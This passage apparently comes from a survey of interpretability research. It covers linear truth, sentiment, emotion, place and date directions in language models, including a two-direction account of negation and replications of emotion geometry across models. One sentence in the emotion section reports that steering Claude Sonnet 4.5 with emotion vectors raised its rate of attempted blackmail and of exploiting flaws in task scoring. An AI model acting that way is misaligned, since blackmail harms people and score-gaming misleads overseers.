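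The last row complicates the causal evidence, because a direction learned from non-factual text still made the models treat many false statements as true, even though that direction is a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because the test used Spanish translation statements without negation, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but they leave the question open. The directions learned from statements about cities and their negations had clearly stronger effects, especially in making the models treat true statements as false, so probability alone is unlikely to explain those effects. Intervening on negated sentences would have been a stronger test.

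### A second direction that flips with negation

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler gave a geometric explanation of the trouble with "not" in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In their account, truth affects an activation along two directions:

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth has the same effect along the general direction t_G in affirmative and negated statements, but its effect along t_P reverses when the statement is negated. Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, whereas Marks and Tegmark had studied only Llama 2.

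Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and μ is zero. The difference of means for the two affirmative statements below is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation | Projection on (1, 2) | Projection on t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
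| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies all the affirmative statements correctly but gets both negated ones wrong. The errors come from the second number, which is positive whenever the sentence names the right country, with or without "not", and so tracks how closely the city and country are associated. Marks and Tegmark had proposed such a "close association" feature. In affirmative sentences the right country makes the statement true, so training a probe only on these does not penalize it for using the association.

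Inversion isn't inevitable, though. On negated statements, the affirmative probe's score for a true statement minus its score for a false one is

2(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe therefore inverts when t_P is longer than t_G, falls to chance when they are equally long, and works when t_G is longer. This matches the change from opposite to perpendicular to aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) later measured that change layer by layer.

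The inversion is almost as strong in a small Qwen model as in the toy case. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

Vicidomini estimates the two directions from four group averages. The vector t_A is the average activation for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and t_N is the same difference for negated statements. Then t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N, and t_P to t_A − t_N. In the toy case, t_A is (2, 4) and t_N is (2, −4), so their sum, (4, 0), points along t_G and their difference, (0, 8), points along t_P.

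These formulas need labels for both truth and polarity. Vicidomini instead extracted the most prominent direction among the true–false differences, without polarity labels. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, so in this model a method that looks for the most prominent difference would tend to find t_P, the direction that flips.

Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes step by step. It uses least-squares regression on affirmative and negated statements together to find a truth direction, and logistic regression to find a second direction that separates the two kinds of statement. The final score is σ(a × truth projection + b × polarity projection + c). The second direction differs from t_P because it detects negation itself, which in effect gives negated sentences a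 different threshold.

*Social Priors* (2026) found the general direction in a later Qwen generation. It fitted Bürger and colleagues' model to Qwen3-32B and obtained an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and on negated ones. With the direction fixed, the AUROC on 200 held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across the study's 15 models, which include fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B. Despite these scores, at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the probe detected only half of the positives in the median model.

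## Sentiment and emotion, from a 2017 recurrent network to the models of 2026

Researchers have studied how models represent sentiment, meaning how favourable or unfavourable a text is, for longer than they have studied how models represent truth. The work began before transformers, with a network trained on product reviews. By 2026 researchers had moved from studying a single scale between bad and good to studying how 171 emotions are arranged within a model.

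### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network processes text in order and updates a single vector at each step. Here the vector had 4,096 numbers, called units, and each step was one byte, roughly a character. They trained the network only to predict the next byte, without labels for which reviews were favourable.

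The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the network's final vector for each text, and noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value at 1 made the network generate reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and fixing it at −1 made it generate complaints, though some still contained a favourable sentence.

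A single unit is a direction that lines up with an axis. Such alignment is less surprising in this kind of recurrent network than in a residual stream, because the network's gates multiply each unit separately, which makes its axes special.

The result depended on the training data. On Yelp reviews, which cover businesses, a classifier on the full vector reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below one that counted short word sequences (95.64%). Radford and colleagues suggested that the network had learned little about topics such as hospitality, which product reviews don't discuss.

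### One direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for sentiment in transformers in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They put positive or negative words into the template "I thought this movie was …, I … it", recorded the activations at the adjectives, and used five methods to find a sentiment direction. Three were difference of means, logistic regression and the first principal component. The fourth, k-means, split the activations into two clusters without labels, and the direction was the line joining their centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), optimised the direction so that swapping activations along it changed the model's answer as much as possible.

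In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Their effects differed more, as the truth directions' effects did. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled film-review sentences, and swapped only the component of their activations along each direction. The DAS direction reversed the model's answer for 53.5% of pairs, difference of means for 17.4%, and a random direction for 0.6%. DAS was trained on the template sentences, so its result did not come simply from fitting the Treebank.

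Negation caused fewer problems for the sentiment direction than for the truth probes. In 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it", the researchers compared the negated word's projection onto the direction at layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2. The projection changed sign between the two layers in 78–100% of cases, depending on the method, so the later layers had evidently reversed the word's sentiment along the same direction. The sample is small, but we would expect this result if the direction represents the sentiment of a phrase and not just of a word.

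The strongest evidence that the model uses the direction comes from removing it. The test included only Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

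Removing the direction at the commas alone caused an 18-point drop. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied the sentiment there from the surrounding words. To study this, Tigges and colleagues used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of them feels about a gala. They measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". Swapping in activations from the opposite story shrank the gap by 38% when done at the words before the commas and by 37% when done at the commas alone. Attention heads also carried the information to the character's name when it reappeared near the end.

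The sentiment stored at the full stop mattered more when the question was further from the opinion. When the question followed directly, the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, the ratio rose to 1.15.

### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A sentiment direction puts fear, anger and grief together at the negative end. Psychologists often separate emotions by two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 arranges emotions in a similar way. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out their method:

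1. Claude writes 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. The stories must not name their emotion.
2. The researchers run the stories through the model and take activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through. They average each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point its emotion should be clear, and then average over the 1,200 stories for emotion e to get μₑ.
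3. They subtract the average over all emotions, dₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + … + μ₁₇₁)/171. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being fiction.
4. They run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and find the principal components that together explain half of the variation. With these components as the columns of U, they remove them from each vector: vₑ = dₑ − UUᵀdₑ.
5. They apply principal component analysis to the 171 vectors and compare each emotion's position on the first two components with human ratings from 1977, which cover 45 of the emotions.

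The first component explained about 27% of the variation among the vectors and correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings. The second explained about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal ratings. The procedure did not force the components to match the ratings.

According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model with the vectors, which changed its preferences and made it more likely to attempt blackmail or exploit flaws in how a task was scored. They expected the broad findings to hold in other models but the details to vary.

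### Replications in open models

Hollowell repeated steps 1–5 on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude and every setting the original study disclosed. Van der Ben and colleagues used two smaller chat models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, which has public training data. They had each model write its own set of stories and ran both sets through both models.

| Model studied | Stories written by | Stories per emotion | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
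|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus 8B | 9 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus 8B | Apertus 8B | 9 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first two come from a single layer, at a relative depth of about two thirds, that Hollowell fixed in advance. The other four give the best result from any layer, which biases those results upward. Van der Ben and colleagues also used a different set of human ratings. With only 45 emotions, the 95% interval around Hollowell's 0.72 is wide, running from 0.54 to 0.85, and includes Claude's 0.81.

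With those reservations, valence replicated in all three open models. Arousal is more doubtful. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 nearly equals the original, but Hollowell counts an axis as replicated only if it is stable across sets of emotions and across layers, and arousal wasn't stable across either. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43. The correlation also changed sign several times before layer 27 of 46 and was strong only in later layers.

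This instability accounts for an apparent disagreement with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Sun and colleagues used labelled online comments to extract 27 emotion vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, then compared them with the model's own ratings of the emotion words. One component matched valence (0.89), but no single component matched arousal well (0.54 at best). A ridge regression on several components raised the match for arousal to 0.87 in Llama and to 0.79 and 0.81 in two Qwen3 models, but a regression on only 27 points can easily overstate the fit. When they projected 44,728 individual words onto the fitted directions, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal figure to the lack of context, since arousal depends more on the situation than valence does.

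The results also depended on which model wrote the stories. In both models that van der Ben and colleagues tested, arousal was weak with stories by Apertus and about twice as strong with stories by Gemma, so a model doesn't simply do best on its own stories. Gemma's stories may contain more cues to arousal, though the researchers haven't checked.

Valence also appeared at different depths. In Gemma 2 27B, the correlation averaged about 0.47 over the first 22 layers, rose over the next five and then stayed near 0.73 for most of the remaining layers. In Apertus, it was close to zero until layer 17 of 32 and passed 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma 4 E4B, by contrast, it peaked early, at layer 13 or 16 of 42 depending on the stories, and with Apertus's stories it had fallen almost to zero by layer 18. The two generations of Gemma therefore differ more in this respect than Gemma 2 and Apertus do, but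 they also differ in size and training, and the studies used different numbers of stories.

Later layers of Gemma 4 may still represent valence despite the fall in its correlation with the first component. The emotion vectors kept a similar arrangement throughout the network, so valence may only have stopped being the largest difference among them. If so, a probe trained on valence ratings might still detect it.

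### Comparing whole arrangements

Researchers can also compare models without human ratings. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extracted 21 emotion vectors from each of twelve models and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of emotions, which gives a list of 210 numbers per model. If "afraid" is close to "nervous" and far from "calm" in two models, their lists will agree on those pairs even though the vectors aren't comparable.

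The rank correlation between lists was 0.74–0.92 among the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and was highest between the two Llama models. Between base and chat versions of the same model it was 0.92 or above, so assistant training changed the arrangement little.

Gemma 3 1B was the exception. Its chat version agreed with the other chat models at only 0.53–0.63, and its base version agreed with all the other models at only about 0.2. In the base version, activations for unrelated neutral sentences were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, and the computation became numerically unstable in the later layers. Jeong therefore treats the Gemma figures as unreliable, not as evidence of a different arrangement.

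Jeong also warns that the vectors depend on how they are extracted. When Jeong extracted them from text that the models generated, and varied choices such as the number of samples, the layer and the token position, two extractions from the same model could agree at only 0.02–0.03. A failure to match an earlier study's emotion vectors is therefore hard to interpret unless both studies used the same procedure.

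Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, found a milder version of the same problem. They extracted vectors for six emotions from Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral 3, which accept images as well as text. Their material was stories from three writers, two collections of photographed faces and two sets of synthetic images. The median correlation between arrangements of the six vectors was 0.95 across models given the same material, but 0.66 within a model given different material. Six emotions give only 15 pairs to compare, but the result fits what van der Ben and colleagues found with stories. Valence was again steadier than arousal.

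### How much the words alone supply

A story about joy that never uses the word "joy" may still use "laughed" more often than a story about grief. To measure how much of the result such vocabulary could explain, Hollowell averaged the embeddings of each story's tokens, taken before Gemma 2's first layer. This average ignores word order, so it doesn't capture who feels what or whether a "not" applies.

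The first component of these averages already had a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings, compared with 0.72 at layer 31, and "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The valence result in Gemma 2 is therefore partly a result about word vectors. Hollowell notes that Hollis and Westbury had found valence among the leading components of word vectors in 2016. The correlation for arousal rose more, from 0.18 in these averages to 0.67 at layer 31. Arousal is therefore better evidence than valence that the network's layers compute something about emotion, although Hollowell doesn't count the arousal axis as replicated.

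Other models may represent valence differently, since the first component in Apertus had almost no correlation with valence in the early layers. Hollowell lists repeating the test on a second model as future work.

Hollowell also searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the token with the highest projection on each vector. For 90 of the 171 emotions (53%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Many of the numerals were part of placeholders for people's names, such as "NAME_1". This resembles the commas and names in Pythia, but random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66% of the time), so the pattern may have nothing to do with emotion. However, the surrounding passages usually suited the emotion.

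### Steering with emotion directions

Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the models use these vectors. Three other studies intervened on the activations, and their results don't entirely agree.

Sun and colleagues steered models with their valence and arousal directions while the models continued neutral stories and answered factual questions. A separate model rated the output on scales from 1 to 5. Steering towards positive valence raised the valence rating by 0.75, and steering towards negative valence lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised the arousal rating by 0.50, and steering towards low arousal lowered it by 0.16, with almost no effect on valence. Steering along valence in either direction also raised the arousal rating, perhaps because strongly pleasant or unpleasant language tends to be arousing.

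Xing and colleagues added emotion vectors to Qwen3-VL's activations for images of faces. This changed the model's answer about the person's emotion for 47% of images on average, and its answer about gender for only 2%. Vectors derived from stories worked about as well as vectors derived from faces, although the cosine similarity between the two kinds was only 0.15–0.31. Removing the space spanned by the six emotion vectors impaired emotion recognition much more than removing a random space of the same size.

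Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removed the first principal component of nine emotion averages from the models' activations. The accuracy of a logistic regression trained to classify sentiment from the unaltered activations fell by 5.5 points in Llama 3 8B, 15.8 in Qwen3 1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3 8B, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. The drop shows that the probe relied on the direction, but not whether the model did. The similar experiment on Pythia by Tigges and colleagues is stronger evidence that a model uses such a direction, because it measured the model's own answers.

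When Radwan added the direction instead, it steered Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen or Gemma models. Radwan attributes this to differences between families, which seems doubtful because Sun and colleagues steered Qwen3, and Xing and colleagues steered both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Radwan's method of extracting the direction is a more likely cause, and a study of Qwen2.5 suggests one possible fault in it.

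### Emotion and sentiment compared in Qwen2.5

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* whether emotion vectors and a sentiment direction are the same. They extracted eight emotion vectors from the 0.5B and 3B chat models of Qwen2.5, then computed a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative vectors from the average of the four positive ones. For the sentiment direction, they took the difference of means between positive and negative texts, using either tweets or SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

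| Model and texts | Cosine similarity of valence and sentiment | The same, after removing neutral components | Share of sentiment direction within the emotion space, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SST-2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3B, SST-2 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 41% |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 3B, tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 | 63% |

Before removal, the directions looked almost unrelated. In both models, a single component explained over 99% of the variation among neutral texts, and a small difference between emotions along it could outweigh all other differences. Suppose the first number in each direction is the neutral component, the valence direction is (10, 1), and the sentiment direction is (0, 1). Their cosine similarity would be 0.10, and removing the first number would raise it to 1.

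The last column gives the share of the sentiment direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the eight emotion vectors. Random spaces of the same dimension contain about 1% or less. So sentiment and emotion overlap heavily in these models, but a third or more of the sentiment direction's squared length lies outside the emotion space.

Removing the neutral component also made the valence direction effective for steering. Khan and colleagues added each direction at 5% of the activation's length and measured the change in the log probability of "positive" relative to "negative". For tweets in the 3B model, the uncorrected valence direction had an effect of 0.28, less than the largest effect among 50 random directions (0.59). The corrected direction had an effect of 1.21, close to the sentiment direction's 1.31. Radwan's method doesn't remove the neutral component, which may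 be why it failed to steer Qwen.

It is harder to establish whether the models normally rely on the emotion vectors. Removing the whole uncorrected emotion space at one layer reduced accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points in both models, compared with less than 1 point for random spaces. But it also changed the activations far more. In the 3B model, the change was 8.1% of their squared length, compared with 0.35% for random spaces. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the removal for each text until the two changes were the same size. Removing the emotion space then reduced accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing a random space in the 0.5B model, and by 1.1 points more in the 3B model. On SST-2, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

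## Place and date in language models since 2023

Latitudes and dates are matters of record, so they allow a more exact test than emotions, which studies have to measure with human ratings that differ between groups of raters. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City; historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name or headline through base models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families and saved the activation at its last token in every layer. They then used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations.

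They scored the probes on held-out names by R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that only matches that guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table gives R² for Llama 2 at a relative depth of 0.6.

| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 13B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
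| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headline date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The probes fit better in larger models on every dataset. Within each model, the fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed the same trends, but the fit was much worse than in Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap comes from training data, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probes and got an R² of 0.74 for world places and 0.70 for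 year of death in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 in the smallest Llama 2.

The nonlinear probe was a small network with 256 hidden units. Its R² was at most 0.02 higher than the linear probe's across all datasets and model sizes, and 0.10 lower on headlines in the 7B model. A linear probe can therefore decode most of what the nonlinear probe can about place and date.

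Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name made little difference to the fit, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it markedly. Adding a full stop to headlines and taking the activation there improved the fit, which is similar to how Pythia stores sentiment at punctuation marks.

### A map in the model or in the probe

A high R² doesn't show that a model holds a map, since the probe may only be giving each place its country's average. If the model had a perpendicular direction of length 1 for each country, d₁, d₂ and so on, and nothing else about location, a latitude probe could do this with the weights

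w = lat₁d₁ + lat₂d₂ + …,

where lat₁ is the average latitude of places in country 1. For any place in that country, w·h equals lat₁. The resulting map would even be better than the real ones. Barenholtz calculated that giving every place the average coordinates of its true country yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, above anything in the table.

Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training data to test whether the model represented more than country membership. If it represented only country membership, a held-out country's direction would never appear in the training data, and ridge regression would give it no weight. The probes would then put places in all the held-out countries at roughly the same spot, near the average of the training places. Instead, the probes tended to put each held-out country in the right position relative to others, though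 not at the right coordinates.

The loss of accuracy was measured by proximity error, the share of places whose predictions fall closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 70B model, proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were held out, from 0.121 to 0.188 when US states were, and from 0.262 to 0.433 when New York boroughs were.

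These results rule out the simplest version of the objection, but Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of membership features would also explain them. With Belgium held out, a "Western Europe" feature learned from France and the Netherlands would still put Brussels in about the right place. Barenholtz held out whole continents, so the probe had no countries from the same continent to learn from, and it did not generalize. R² for Llama 2 7B fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the median prediction for Europe was wrong by 34 degrees of latitude and 24 of longitude.

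However, Llama 2 7B's activations encode more about a place's location than its country. Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and true longitude at 0.53. The ordinary probe's correlations were only 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because its weights mostly serve to tell countries apart.

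Date probes do better than place probes on held-out tests. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a century at a time, proximity error in the 70B model rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. For the three middle periods, Llama 2 7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years, about the same as the 101 years for a random split. It was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. The probe can estimate dates that fall between those in its training data, but not reliably dates outside that range.

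Barenholtz objects that the date probes mostly find the right century, since their predictions within a century barely correlate with the true dates (0.12 at best). In a dataset covering almost 3,000 years, though, constructing a timeline is mostly a matter of ordering the centuries. Performance drops only slightly when a century is held out, which suggests that the probe doesn't get that order only from its labels. Release dates are a finer test because they all fall within 70 years, and the 70B model still reached 0.885 on them. Barenholtz did not analyse that dataset, so it is unknown how much of that figure simpler text statistics could match.

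### What word statistics already supply

A model might also place cities correctly because neighbouring cities appear in similar texts. This idea is older than transformers. In 2012, researchers predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from how often their names occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*, as Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) recount in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*.

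In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared transformers with Word2Vec's fixed word vectors. They trained linear probes on 3,527 cities and measured how much smaller the error was than with shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for the larger BERT, 47% for the larger RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and 36% for GPT-2. Average errors were thousands of kilometres. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed these weak results to the models' small size (the largest had about 345 million parameters), but they did not test word vectors on their own data.

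The simplest baseline in Barenholtz's comparison averages the fixed vectors of the words in a name. A stronger baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so Paris, Texas, and Paris, France, have different vectors. Each article's vector is trained to predict the words around links to that article. All rows in the table below use the same held-out names.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
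|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Fixed vectors recover more than half of what Llama 2 does, and article vectors nearly match its R² for year of death. The cues can have little to do with geography. For example, the GloVe vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for American universities such as "purdue".

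The language models compare more favourably on median error than on R². Pythia and the article vectors have about the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two probes can have the same R² even if one is much more precise for most places. The article vectors also have an advantage because Barenholtz supplied the correct article for each name, while a language model has to identify which Paris is meant. The greater length of Llama 2's activations has little effect on the comparison, since reducing them to 300 numbers, the length of the word vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02.

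*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also finds that linear probes can recover coordinates from Word2Vec-style models, and traces this to regularities in how words co-occur. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding on held-out names is not enough to show that language models have a map, not that they lack one. That seems right, and it means that a replication in a new model is weak evidence of a map unless it includes a Word2Vec-style baseline.

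### Whether models use place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. In Llama 2 they found several that tracked location or date across different kinds of names, although no one had trained them to. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. The researchers prompted the model with statements that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and held this neuron at a series of fixed values, using nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing the layer 19 neuron's value changed the predicted decade for all three works.

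They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the texts where the model's predictions worsened most. For one "space neuron", these were mostly descriptions of climate, and for another they included a sentence describing a city as among the oldest "in Europe". Both neurons matter for geographical text, but the results can be explained at least as well by neurons that represent a region or climate zone as by neurons that represent a coordinate.

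In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They then used partial least squares to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, from its activations. This regression method looks for a few directions that vary together with the target. For birth years in the 13B model, seven directions gave an R² of 0.91.

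They then added one direction at a time to the activations around the name, at 80 different strengths. Llama 2 13B normally gives Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. Adding one of the directions moved the answer up through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, and down to 1880. The rank correlation between strength and answer was 0.84 for birth year, across 100 held-out people, and 0.55 for longitude.

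The directions were not very specific, however. In the 13B model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.58 for other properties. In the 7B model, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53, so a "birth year" direction there may be largely a direction for bigger numbers. Some effect on other properties is reasonable, since people born later usually die later too.

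The main causal study of place is *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), which covers DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters), a relative of BERT, and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), a GPT-style model. The researchers changed a city's activation in small steps, each moving the probe's prediction closer to the true coordinates or further away.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the last layer's activations. Moving activations in earlier layers towards the city's true coordinates raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and random changes had no effect. When the researchers moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, though not enough to change the classifier's prediction.

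In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how accurately GPT-Neo itself completed "is located in the country of". Moving the activation towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving it in the opposite direction cut accuracy by 50 points, to almost zero. They suggest that the gain was small because the model was already near its best. The large drop is hard to interpret, because 80 steps away from the truth may leave an activation unlike any that the model normally produces, and they ran their random control only on the classifier. Changing the model's own answer from Japan to Argentina would have been more convincing.

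Chen and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes clearly outperformed linear ones, especially in GPT-Neo. They averaged activations over every token of a prompt, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used the name's last token. This difference may explain why the results disagree, but the two studies also used different models.

### Which families researchers have tested

Godey and colleagues applied ridge regression to the same world dataset in six families of next-token models: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama 2. They could recover coordinates to some extent even from the smallest models, and the fit improved with size in each family. BERT and several related models behaved similarly. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but relative to the average error, the differences between countries grew. Places were easier to locate when the training text mentioned their country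 more often.

Barenholtz's study of Llama 2 and Pythia is the only close replication for dates. Heinzerling and Inui also found directions for birth year, death year, latitude and longitude in Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, but they used about 1,000 well-known names per property and fitted the directions to the model's answers.

| Family | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | Repeated | Repeated |
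| GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, mGPT | Repeated | Assumed |
| Mistral, Falcon | Related test | Related test |
| Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen | Assumed | Assumed |

Two newer studies come close to filling the last row, but neither shows what a linear probe would find in the original models. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) recovered coordinates from Llama 3.2 1B, but it studies what models learn from descriptions of local places, not what they already hold. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, then probed them with a nonlinear network. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for curves instead of straight directions, and again uses Llama 2 7B and Gurnee and Tegmark's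 data.

There is also evidence from commercial models that turn a text into a single vector for search. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) built a longitude axis for Google's text-embedding-004 by subtracting the vectors of western places from those of eastern ones. With only two pairs, positions along the axis correlated at 0.94 with true longitude, and a similar axis for latitude reached 0.80. Axes built from dated news articles could order days between the example dates but not days outside them, much like the probes on Llama 2. These are output vectors, though, not activations inside a model that writes text.

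The result holds for place in six families of next-token models with different training data, so it very likely holds for place in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen too. It is much harder to predict how accurate the probes would be and how far they would outperform article vectors.

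## Which factual relations become linear, and why linear structure forms

A latitude or a year is a number, so a single direction can represent it. Most facts link one name to another, such as a country to its capital or a company to its chief executive, and one number can't identify the answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a linear function that returns a whole activation could recover such facts.

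### One map from countries to capitals

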